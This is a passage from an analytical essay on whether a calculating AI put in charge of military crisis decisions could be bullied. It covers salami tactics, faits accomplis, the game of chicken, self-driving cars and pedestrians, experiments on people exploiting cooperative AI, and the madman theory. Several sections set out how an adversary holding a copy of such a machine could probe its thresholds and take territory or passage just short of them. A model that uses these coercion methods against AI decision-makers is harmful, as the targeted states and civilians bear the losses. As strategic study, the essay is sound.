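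The best counts come from Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), he found that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016. Maass, citing the same article, says states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary by the Dartmouth centre where Altman was once a postdoctoral fellow. The data cover all land grabs, including those meant as one-offs, so they measure how common the fait accompli is, not how often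 states take territory in a series of small steps.

Maass doesn't count cases of salami tactics either, but uses the model to derive five conditions that favour them. Retaliation would hurt the defender, the seizure is hard to reverse, the aggressor loses little by carrying it out, the defender has little fear of further seizures, and the aggressor expects to make more. None of these conditions requires the defender to be a machine, or even to be predictable. But an adversary who can foresee the defender's decisions can check most of the conditions instead of guessing.

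Maass chose two case studies because they fit the model, so they illustrate the model more than they test it. In the first, Spain lost Florida much as the machine loses its territory. President James Madison sent an agent to stir up a revolt in West Florida, and in 1810 he annexed the district around Baton Rouge after rebels had seized the Spanish fort there. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, and President James Monroe persuaded the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted without orders. Spain was fighting rebellions across its American empire and feared that a war with the United States would destroy it, so it agreed in 1819 to give up Florida.

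American leaders later made similar calculations as defenders. When Russia detached two regions from Georgia in 2008, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the United States had spent 45 years trying to avoid a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change that approach. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, President Barack Obama said, "We don't need a war."

So human leaders, like the machine, often give in because they would lose more in a fight than the slice is worth. But they give in less reliably. According to the Dickey Center's summary of Altman's book, miscalculated faits accomplis caused many of the wars since 1945. Schelling suspected that the Korean War began this way, as a low-level incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, point out that states have even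 fought wars over remarkably small areas, and argue that the land's material or ethnic value largely cannot explain why these disputes escalate.

It is harder to tell whether the leaders who fight do better overall. They suffer losses in the wars, and a count of seizures does not show how often fighting prevented the next attempt. No list of attempts can include those an aggressor never made because it feared an angry response. If human leaders have an advantage over the machine, much of it may come from deterring attempts in this way.

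### Why fixed red lines invite action just below them

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger that tries to gain by fait accompli and a defender that sets red lines to stop it. If the line is fixed and the defender does nothing about steps that fall short of it, the challenger's gain rises with the size of the step right up to the line and then collapses. The machine in the example has its line at 30, the amount it would lose by fighting. An adversary sure of that number could take the territory in four steps of 29, 29, 29 and 13 instead of slices of 5. An adversary less sure of the number would leave a safety margin, but a good copy of the machine would let it shrink that margin almost to nothing. People also calibrate their steps this way. War on the Rocks describes recurring probes of the US-South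 Korea alliance that minimize the risk of crossing its red lines for retaliation.

Announcing a lower line does not solve the problem. If the owner declared that the machine would fight for every slice, the adversary could check and find that fighting over 5 was never the machine's best choice. In 2018 slides for NSI, an American research company, Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and warns that a threat can be credible against a full attack but not against a fait accompli. According to the US Army War College Press' *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, American deterrence often has this gap because it concentrates on invasions and neglects limited land grabs.

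A line holds better when the acts on either side of it differ in kind. Schelling's intruder can creep from a trivial offence to a serious one only along a continuous scale, and an attack on a manned border post cannot be made in imperceptible steps. This is part of the case for a *tripwire*, a small force placed where an aggressor cannot seize the ground without attacking it. In slides, Altman recommends tripwires as often the best tool, citing West Berlin as the precedent, but concedes that deploying one can itself be a provocation. Maass prefers forces that can delay or defeat a seizure.

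Maass's preference for troops who can hold the ground over a tripwire force looks safer when a calculating machine decides whether to respond. An attack on a tripwire force kills soldiers, and a human government would probably be angry enough to fight back. But a machine that makes each decision afresh may have no more reason to fight than it had before the soldiers died. Troops who can hold the ground do not depend on the machine's decision to respond.

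### Replies open to the machine

The machine could add up its losses instead of judging each slice alone. Suppose it would lose 30 by fighting but would win back everything the adversary has taken so far. Six slices are worth 30, so fighting becomes worthwhile at the seventh, and an adversary that foresees this stops at six. The machine loses 30 instead of 100. It needs neither pride nor a prior commitment, because fighting over the seventh slice is its best choice.

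The calculation changes if the adversary has fortified the earlier slices too heavily for anyone to recover them. A fight over the seventh then saves 5, as before, and only a machine built to go by the running total would start one. Counting this way has other drawbacks. The machine gives up the first 30, and once the total stands at 30, a genuine accident at the border could start a war. Somebody also has to keep a record of the losses. A language model with no memory between consultations would need a list of all earlier losses each time, and its owner would have to decide how far back it should go.

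The owner could also blur the threshold by keeping the machine's valuations secret, for instance in classified instructions that an adversary with a copy of the weights would not have. Suppose the adversary knows only that the threshold lies between 20 and 40, with every value equally likely, and that it would lose 100 in a fight. Its best single step is to take 20. If it knew that the threshold was 30, it would take just under 30, so secrecy reduces the machine's loss on that step by about 10. But the adversary can still take slices of 5 as safely as before.

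The machine can make small slices dangerous to take only by fighting over some of them. Schelling suggested that a state with ambiguous commitments might benefit from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", which he compared to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". For the machine, this means losing 30 to save 5, which it will do only if its designers give it a fixed rule for responding to slices at random. Booby traps also catch people who meant no harm, such as the drunken soldiers, and an adversary that wants to stay out of trouble can't be sure how.

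The machine could also answer small steps with small penalties. In June 1945 French forces were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman left them in place and notified Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and Schelling reports that the message worked.

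In the example, suppose that with a reply of this sort the machine loses 2, the adversary loses 3, and the machine has an even chance of recovering the slice. The machine loses 5 if it does nothing and an average of 4.5 if it replies (2 from the reply plus 2.5 from the slice), so it replies. The adversary can expect to keep 2.5 but lose 3, so it leaves the slice alone. This holds even for the twentieth slice, so the reasoning that ran back from the last slice to the first now protects the machine at every step. Maass recommends that governments prepare a range of replies that would harm them less, including non-military sanctions, cyber operations and seizures of their own elsewhere.

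The adversary can respond by taking smaller slices. A reply that costs 2 and works half the time is not worth making over anything worth less than 4, so the machine would leave slices of 3 unanswered unless it keeps a running total and waits until one reply can win back two slices together. The adversary may also want the slice for more than its value as land. Altman and Lee argue that states often seize territory to be seen seizing it. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions when Russia took Crimea and judged it worth them, although they may have done more harm than he foresaw. At the end of 2015, with Russia still holding Crimea, his prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion.

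Small replies can also provoke retaliation. Russia answered the sanctions with an embargo on European farm products, and a longer exchange could grow into the war both sides were trying to avoid. The machine's owner also has to keep ships, sanctions and cyber tools ready for years around places it barely values. Maass calls this the dilemma of deterring salami tactics, because aggressors are most likely to use them where the defender does not want to spend money.

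## Committing first in a game of chicken

Salami tactics are slow, and they work only when an adversary can take what it wants in pieces. An adversary that wants something indivisible, such as passage through a blockade, can instead try to leave the machine with the last chance to prevent a disaster. If the machine always takes that chance, the adversary gets its way. The game of chicken is the usual model of such a contest.

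### The game in numbers

Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each must either swerve or drive on. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both drive on, they crash and lose 10 each. Each cell of the table lists the adversary's result first and the machine's second.

| | Machine swerves | Machine drives on |
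|---|---|---|
| **Adversary swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Adversary drives on** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the machine is sure that the adversary will drive on, it swerves, because swerving loses 1 and driving on loses 10. If it is sure that the adversary will swerve, it drives on, because driving on gains 1 and swerving gains nothing. The adversary faces the same payoffs, so the game has two equilibria in which one side yields and the other drives on. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

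In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Let p be the chance that the adversary drives on. The machine's expected results are

swerving: −1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −p

driving on: −10 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 11p.

These are equal when p = 0.1, so the machine is then indifferent between its two choices. If the machine also drives on with probability 0.1, the adversary is indifferent too. They then crash in one game in a hundred, and each side loses 0.1 on average.

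By the same calculation, even a small chance that the adversary will drive on is enough to make a calculating machine swerve. It swerves whenever it puts that chance above 10%. If the loss from a crash is C instead of 10, the threshold is 1/C, so a machine that puts the loss from a war at 1,000 swerves at any chance above 0.1%.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

If the adversary moves first, it can throw its steering wheel out of the car where the other driver can see, an image Payne credits to Schelling. The adversary can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. The machine can now choose only between losing 1 and losing 10, so it swerves. By giving up an option, the adversary has turned an average loss of 0.1 into a certain gain of 1.

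Saying "I will not swerve" would achieve much less. The machine could work out that the adversary would also rather lose 1 than 10, and so would swerve if the machine held its course. The adversary has to make swerving either impossible or worse for itself than a crash, which with these numbers means adding a penalty of more than 9. A prime minister might do this by publicly vowing to resign if the country gives way.

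The machine might command a naval blockade during a crisis. The adversary sends armed, unmanned ships towards the blockade with orders to fire on anything in their path. The ships have no radio receivers, so nobody can call them back. The machine would lose 1 by moving its own ships aside and 10 by holding its position and fighting, so it moves them aside.

A human admiral might well do the same. Schelling observes that people cross busy streets against the lights and deter truck drivers by stepping in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. Throwing out the wheel brings an expected gain only if the other side gives way more than ten times in eleven. An adversary with a copy of the machine can check how often it gives way before committing, which the adversary could seldom do with an admiral.

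### What the tactic needs

The adversary's commitment has to be irreversible, or nearly so, and the machine has to see it and take it seriously. It also has to come before any commitment by the machine. If the machine has already committed irreversibly to driving straight, an adversary that does the same will cause a crash instead of forcing the machine to swerve.

An adversary can win by bluffing even when the machine calculates that the threat is probably empty. Suppose the machine assigns an 85% chance that the adversary threw out a spare steering wheel and will swerve after all. Its expected loss is 0.15 if it swerves and 0.65 if it drives on, so it swerves. If the adversary bluffs too often, a machine that keeps a record will lower its estimate of the chance that the adversary will drive on, and the bluff stops working once that estimate falls below 10%.

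In a game of chicken, the shrinking distance between the cars sets a deadline. Many crises have no such deadline, so a machine that picks the best option at each moment will stall for as long as stalling is better for it than yielding. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, argues that compellence must have a deadline for this reason. During the dispute over Soviet missiles in Cuba, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviet Union that he was prepared to wait until hell froze over. The notes call this very bad strategy because the Soviets could have delayed until the missiles were ready to fire.

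### Good sensors as a liability

A threat cannot influence someone who does not receive it. Schelling makes this point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, and teachers at the US Army War College repeat it in War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a discussion of his work. They add that communicating with an enemy takes effort, and that it is not enough to have a powerful weapon and hope for the best. In a game of chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if the other driver is looking down at a phone and doesn't see this, neither car turns and they crash.

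Suppose a machine swerves if it sees that its adversary has thrown away the steering wheel, and otherwise drives on. The adversary gains 1 if the machine swerves and loses 10 if they crash. If the machine's cameras detect the discarded wheel 80% of the time, an adversary that throws it away expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, a loss of 1.2, so it does better to keep the wheel. If the owner installs cameras that detect it 99% of the time, the adversary expects a gain of 0.89, so the upgrade makes the machine worth coercing. The owner still has good reason to buy the better cameras, because a machine that misses things will eventually crash into an adversary that overestimated its cameras.

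Accurate inference has a more mixed effect. The machine might have to infer from intercepted signals and photographs of the hulls that the unmanned ships have no receivers. The better it is at this, the easier it is to coerce with a real commitment. But it would also be better at detecting that the ships do have receivers when the adversary is bluffing.

RAND judged that machines would probably read human signals worse than people do. This weakens the bullying argument, because a machine that misses signals is harder to bully, but it also makes it easier to blunder into a war with the machine. To make the machine even harder to bully, its owner could announce that it accepts no messages during a crisis, but then it would also miss a message that the next ship is carrying refugees.

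### Cars that always stop

Self-driving cars come closer to being calculating decision-makers than any other machine the public meets every day. A pedestrian who steps into the road is fairly well committed to crossing, because getting back to the kerb takes time and the car can detect exactly what the pedestrian has done.

In a 2019 essay, Payne describes a concept car from Jaguar Land Rover with large cartoon-like eyes above its front bumper. The eyes turn towards a woman who is about to step into the road, although the car detects her with other sensors. Payne thinks the eyes are there to make her less sure what the car will do. Without them, people could be almost certain that a car approved for public roads had noticed them and would stop. They would step out whenever they liked, and the remaining human drivers would drive recklessly around such cars. He describes this as the reverse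 of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, since everyone would know that the car was going to back down.

Displays on cars may not create that doubt. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which 153 people said how they would cross in front of a fully self-driving car, with and without an external display that communicates with pedestrians. With the display, the number who would cross immediately rose from one to 13, and the share who would wait for the car to stop fell from 41% to 30%. Eyes that show a pedestrian that the car has detected her could easily have the same effect.

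Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed road crossings as a game of chicken in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually give way, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and some drivers are drunk or distracted. Suppose a pedestrian values crossing now at 1 and being hit at −10,000. Crossing then makes sense only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. A few bad drivers are therefore enough to keep pedestrians on the pavement, which benefits every careful driver.

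Self-driving cars take that benefit away. In Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians can cross with impunity if the car can see far enough ahead and is going slowly enough to brake. He also assumes that manufacturers will make the cars cautious and law-abiding. He notes that being a sociopath who would rather die than lose is a good way to win at chicken, and no manufacturer will sell a car that behaves like that. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

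Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible futures. Pedestrians might take over city centres, governments might stop them with fences and jaywalking fines, or people might keep driving themselves because a human driver, unlike a self-driving car, still has a chance in a game of chicken. Hulse's *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* connects the argument to an older theory that people respond to safer roads by taking more risks.

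A mixture of cars could restore some of the doubt. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, imagine that some cars put people outside the car first and others put their own passengers first, and that a pedestrian cannot tell which kind is coming. Let a be the pedestrian's result from a collision, c the result from crossing while the car stops, and e the result from waiting. If only the first kind of car stops, crossing is worthwhile when that kind makes up at least

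(e − a)/(c − a)

of the traffic. With a = −10, c = 1 and e = 0, this again comes to ten in eleven. If a collision costs 1,000, about one assertive car in a thousand is enough to keep the pedestrian waiting. But the assertive cars in the model rank stopping below a minor collision. Yoo and Slavkovik intend this ranking only for dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and expect such cars to yield at marked crossings like any others. A pedestrian who knew that could still step out at a marked crossing without much worry.

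### How driverless taxis changed

The reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo's early driverless taxis would always let a human driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together.

Waymo's cars became pushier during 2025. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that they had started to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and needed to do so to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. She also spoke to a man who had crossed in front of a Waymo, which began to accelerate the moment he was clear of it, and he immediately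 guessed that the company had changed the programming.

Waymo, which has extensive practical experience, found that giving way every time caused too many problems, and changed the rule. It is less clear that bullying was the reason. Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, which they could do even if everyone around them were polite. None of these reports includes a count of how often people stepped out on purpose because they expected a Waymo to stop. The new assertiveness also seems to concern who goes first, and nobody has suggested that Waymo's cars now keep going when a person is in the way.

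A real self-driving car is also less certain to stop than the one in the theory. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls between Waymos and both pedestrians and cyclists.

Researchers have tested pedestrians more directly, with mixed results. A 2022 survey of 493 people in Australia, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), found them more willing to make risky crossings in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes a 2016 study in which people who met an apparently driverless car mostly stepped out without hesitation, but took more care if it drove aggressively. It also cites a 2020 study that found no discernible difference in how people dealt with fully self-driving and human-driven cars.

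In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a car that did not always give way. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters and the car won 43%. In about a quarter of these encounters, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. The experimenters had to make three emergency stops. People might yield more often on a real street, because the volunteers presumably trusted the experimenters not to let anyone get hurt.

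### Do people exploit machines that cooperate?

Pedestrians may treat driverless cars differently because they are surer that the cars will stop, or because they feel less bad about making a machine wait. Experiments with money can separate these explanations. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people recruited online play simple games against an anonymous human or an AI. The game of chicken had 204 participants. Both players earned 70 points if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If only one gave way, that player earned 20 points and the other earned 100. A hundred points were worth two dollars.

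Participants gave way to a human in 69% of games and to the AI in 56%. About as many expected the AI to give way (70%) as expected a human to (67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Among those who expected the other player to give way, 73% gave way themselves when playing a human, but only 57% did when playing the AI.

A player who cared only about money should have driven on whenever they thought the other player was more than 40% likely to give way, because driving on then had the higher expected payoff (100q against 70q + 20(1 − q), where q is the probability that the other player gives way). Most people who expected a human to give way still held back. Players could predict the human's choice about as well as the AI's, so predictability does not explain why they exploited the AI more.

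The evidence from chicken is fairly weak. Karpus and colleagues tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have just missed the conventional limit of 0.05, and the 13-point gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 26. When they reran the game during the pandemic with 214 people and different descriptions of the AI, more participants gave way than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general.

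The effect was much larger in their Trust game, in which the second player knows that the first has cooperated and can either share the proceeds or take everything. Second players shared with a human 75% of the time and with the AI 34% of the time. In another game, which began with an act of pure kindness, 43% of participants returned a human's kindness and 22% returned an AI's. Those who took advantage of the AI felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a human. A wish to beat the AI does not seem to explain these results, because participants cooperated with it about as often as with a human in a game where not cooperating would have put them ahead of it but cost them money.

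In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games, Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the first study. They did not repeat chicken. The table gives the share of people who cooperated, counting only second players in the Trust game. An odds ratio below 1 means less cooperation with the AI.

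| Game and country | With a human | With an AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, United States | 75% | 34% | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.34) |
| Trust, Japan | 66% | 56% | 0.65 (0.33 to 1.28) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% | 0.58 (0.33 to 1.01) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% | not reported |

Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Japanese participants averaged 2.5. The researchers describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, but their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed there. The data suggest that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, but the difference is clear only in the Trust game.

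None of these experiments lets a player commit first. The AI in the chicken game copied the choices of earlier human players instead of calculating its own, so it refused to give way about three times in ten. That makes it unlike the robot described in LMU's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. There, the senior author, Ophelia Deroy, warns that people will use a robot for their own ends once they realise it will be cooperative "no matter what".

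The computer player's earnings in the first set of games also benefited nobody, whereas a military machine would act for a country. Karpus and colleagues cite evidence that people share more with a computer when a human receives its winnings. But the guilt that protected human players in these games probably does little to protect a foreign leader from a hostile government. Replacing the leader with a machine might therefore change that government's behavior less than replacing a human player changed the behavior of Americans playing for two dollars.

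### The person in the road

A self-driving car stops for a pedestrian because its makers count injuring them as a loss. Suppose stopping counts as a loss of 1 and hitting someone as a loss of 10, of which only 0.5 is damage to the car. If the makers cared only about the car, a collision would be a smaller loss than stopping, and a calculating car would drive on.

The designers of a weapon are not trying to keep the enemy safe. Payne contrasts the Jaguar, which will always protect the pedestrian, with an imaginary military AI whose main goal is to get what its owner wants. "If you step in front of it, it might just run you down," he writes. To win against such a machine, an adversary must be able to hurt the machine's own side, not merely put itself in danger.

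Suppose the adversary sends a small patrol boat with a jammed rudder across the path of a destroyer under the machine's command. A collision would sink the boat and scratch the destroyer, so the machine holds its course. The adversary could threaten to go to war over the boat, but the jammed rudder doesn't commit it to war, and it could still change its mind after the collision.

States also get less practice than pedestrians and taxi companies. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, so the company had many chances to notice that they were too passive and adjust them. The owner of a military machine might discover the same fault during its first serious crisis, after the adversary had taken what it wanted.

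The comparison with the car becomes close again if the people in the way are civilians. An adversary could send fishing boats carrying hidden supplies through the blockade. A machine designed to give great weight to civilian deaths would let the boats pass if it couldn't stop them without killing the crews. A human admiral who obeyed the laws of war might have to do the same, but the adversary could check in advance what the machine would do, including how many fishermen would have to be on each boat for the machine to let it pass.

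## The missing fear of an irrational response

An adversary that makes a series of small encroachments, or commits itself so that it cannot back down, is betting that the machine will not fight when fighting would leave it worse off. The bet is riskier against a human government, because a humiliated president might fight anyway. According to the bullying argument, this risk deters adversaries, and a government removes it by handing the decision to a calculating machine.

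### Anger as a guarantee

The economist Robert Frank gives an example in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Smith covets Jones's briefcase, which is worth $200. If Smith steals it, Jones can recover it by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones is calculating, he would let the briefcase go, and Smith, who can predict this, steals it. If Smith instead thinks Jones would go to court out of fury, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to sue.

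Jack Hirshleifer, another American economist, had made a similar argument about emotions in general in 1987. He argued that anger guarantees threats that would be against a person's interest to carry out, and that gratitude does the same for promises. The guarantee works only if other people can tell that the person feels the emotion. Frank thinks blushing and trembling help with this because they are hard to fake. A calculating machine does not feel anger and has no face that could show it.

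The ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, shows in dollars what this kind of temper is worth. The game is played once. One player proposes how to split $10 with another. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely calculating player accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows the other player is like this offers one cent.

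People do much better than that. Colin Camerer, who reviewed the experiments in *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), found that proposers most often offer 40 to 50% of the money, and that responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time. Suppose responders refuse $2 half the time and always accept $4. A proposer who offers $2 then earns $4 on average, and one who offers $4 earns $6. Even a selfish proposer therefore offers $4, so a responder who might refuse $2 gets $3.99 more than one who is sure to accept any offer.

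Spite seems to weaken when people have more to lose, and a war puts far more at risk than a few dollars. Andersen and colleagues found in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) that refusals of unfair offers almost disappeared when the sums were very large. But a leader who starts a war out of spite personally bears only a small part of the losses.

### Leaving something to chance

Few people would expect even a furious leader to destroy their own country over a border town. Schelling's solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government does something that might lead to nuclear war instead of threatening to start one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One climber cannot believably threaten to jump, because both would die, but can move closer to the edge, where either might slip.

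Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 10 to each, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would choose the war, but each would rather run a risk of up to 1% than give way, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. The state that will accept more risk, or seems likely to, wins. A calculating machine can also compete this way, but an adversary that has learned its values knows it will back down at 1%. A human leader with the same values might refuse to back down out of pride, or lose control of a submarine captain, and nobody could predict how much risk that leader would run.

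The *madman theory* relies on the same kind of doubt, but about the leader's mind. The nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg set it out in a 1959 lecture. According to Roseanne McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, he described two sorts of madness that could help a blackmailer. The blackmailer may be so erratic that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he may calculate perfectly well but from abnormal values, such as indifference to casualties. Schelling likewise thought that a state could be worse off for being "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself", a description that nearly fits a calculating AI.

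Richard Nixon gave the theory its name. He reportedly told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that "we can't restrain him when he is angry", and expected them to beg for peace within days. Ellsberg did not think Nixon had got the idea from him, and told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

A calculating AI is easy for a seemingly irrational opponent to coerce, and is itself poor at appearing irrational. In a game of chicken, a chance of war just above 0.1% can be enough to make the AI back down, and Ellsberg's erratic blackmailer poses ten times that risk. The madman theory depends on someone behaving sensibly. In *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, Boys describes a dilemma in which the show of irrationality relies on rational diplomacy to resolve the crisis.

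### How a little doubt protects a defender

David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that a little doubt about whether a defender is calculating may be enough to deter challengers. They started from the chain-store paradox, in which a defender known to be calculating yields to one challenger after another. They changed one assumption by having the challengers see a small chance, s, that the defender is stubborn, meaning that it fights every time, even when fighting leaves it worse off.

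A challenger that stays out gets nothing. If it challenges and the defender yields, it gains b, a number between 0 and 1. If the defender fights, the challenger gets b − 1, which is a loss. A calculating defender also loses by fighting, but it gains if later challengers stay out.

At the last challenge, a calculator has nothing left to protect, so only a stubborn defender fights. The challenger expects

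s(b − 1) + (1 − s)b = b − s,

and stays out when s is greater than b. With b at 0.5, it has to think the defender more likely than not to be stubborn.

With two challenges left, a calculator has a reason to fight, because a fight may persuade the last challenger that it is stubborn. But if s is below b, it cannot gain by fighting every time, since a fight would then tell the last challenger nothing. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the challenger's estimate from s to b, the level at which the last challenger no longer minds whether it goes in or stays out. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a fight equals s divided by the total chance of a fight, so that total chance must be s/b. The challenger facing it stays out if s/b is greater than b, that is, if s is greater than b². Each earlier challenge adds another factor of b, so with n challenges left the challenger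 stays out when

s > bⁿ.

At b = 0.5, the doubt needed to deter a challenger falls from 50% with one challenge left to about 3% with five left and about 0.1% with ten left. If twenty challengers each start with a doubt of 0.1%, the first eleven stay out without a fight. If they have no doubt, all twenty enter and the defender yields to each one.

Challengers with more to gain, or less to lose from a fight, are harder to keep out. At b = 0.9, the doubt has to exceed about 35% to keep them out with ten challenges left, and about 12% with twenty.

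A calm, calculating defender can also benefit from this doubt. It fights early challengers because it gains by passing for a stubborn defender. A machine that looks ahead can therefore keep this protection while staying calm, but loses it once the adversary is certain that it is calculating. An adversary with a faithful copy of the machine can become certain very quickly by running the copy through the last challenge and watching it yield.

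### Whether leaders gain from seeming mad

McManus (2021) found in *Crazy Like a Fox* that leaders with a reputation for madness were less safe than most, although doubt about how they would respond might be expected to protect them. McManus scored leaders' reputations from news reports, then looked at which states threatened or used force against which others.

McManus tested general deterrence with 62,384 observations, each recording whether one state started a military dispute with another in a given year. A state did so in 0.7% of them. For a pair of states at that average, her corrected estimates imply that the chance rises to about 1.1% if the potential target's leader has a slight reputation for madness, and to about 6% if the reputation is strong. The result for strong reputations held when she excluded American news sources and when she compared only closely matched leaders.

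McManus also studied 759 disputes that had already begun. The target responded with military action in 42% of them. A strong reputation for madness on the part of the leader who started the dispute raises the chance of a military response from that average to about 59%. This estimate depends on only about 14 disputes, and the effect disappeared when she kept only the disputes in which a state wanted to change the status quo. Leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than others to respond militarily when other states challenged them, though this result depended on where she drew the line between strong and slight reputations.

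Leaders who seemed slightly mad did meet less resistance from targets in one situation, when their country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. This finding comes from her corrected analysis, which fixed a miscoding of relative military strength.

News reports may call leaders mad because they behave aggressively, and other states may confront them for the same reason. Saddam Hussein appears repeatedly among the observations that most influenced the results. McManus controls for recent disputes, but a study of this kind cannot completely separate a leader's reputation from the conduct that earned it.

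Her study of types of madness suggests why the average effect is so poor. She sorts leaders by whether their opponents thought they had extreme values or couldn't calculate consistently, and by whether this applied all the time or only to some issues and provocations. The table gives her example of each type and the effect she predicts on coercion.

| | Extreme values, but calculates | Does not always calculate |
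|---|---|---|
| **Only over some issues or provocations** | Adolf Hitler, 1938: helpful | Nikita Khrushchev, 1958–59: potentially helpful |
| **All the time** | Saddam Hussein, facing George W. Bush: harmful | Muammar Gaddafi, facing Ronald Reagan: harmful |

In early September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, described Hitler as "half mad", but after meeting him he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". The British concluded that Hitler wanted the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, so badly that refusing him would certainly mean war. Hitler assured them that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. According to McManus, enough of them believed or hoped this was true that giving way seemed likely to bring peace.

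Twenty years later, Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin. British officials feared that he might start a war in a fit of temper and were ready to make concessions. President Dwight Eisenhower was willing to run the risk, and Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum. British intelligence saw Saddam as a rational man with a large appetite for risk and power, and the Bush administration decided to remove him. McManus uses these cases to illustrate her theory and accepts that other things affected the outcomes.

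The type of madness she expects to help most does not require irrationality. A designer could make a calculating machine place an extreme value on one harbour and ordinary values on everything else. An adversary that read those values correctly would leave the harbour alone.

Schwartz views the madman theory more favorably than McManus does. In the five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz, 2023), seeming mad gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but hurt them significantly at home. Schwartz applies this finding to President Donald Trump's trade war in *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (Responsible Statecraft, 2025). Voters want competent leaders, so a leader who seems crazy loses their approval, and foreign governments start to doubt that the leader can keep the policy going. Trump paused his tariffs for 90 days after a bad reaction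 from the public and business, before he had struck any deals. An AI that seemed irrational could cause the same problem if the government that installed it needs votes.

Other recent assessments are harsher. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that leaders rarely convince anyone they are mad, and that erratic threats are hard to understand. In 1969 Nixon raised the alert level of some nuclear forces to frighten Moscow into putting pressure on North Vietnam. The Soviets noticed, but may have thought he was warning them about their border conflict with China. Latham (2026) thinks, in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, that the alert did make the Soviets more cautious, although it did not end the war. He adds that erratic behaviour works only if the leader is self-controlled most of the time, because it no longer frightens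 other governments once they expect it.

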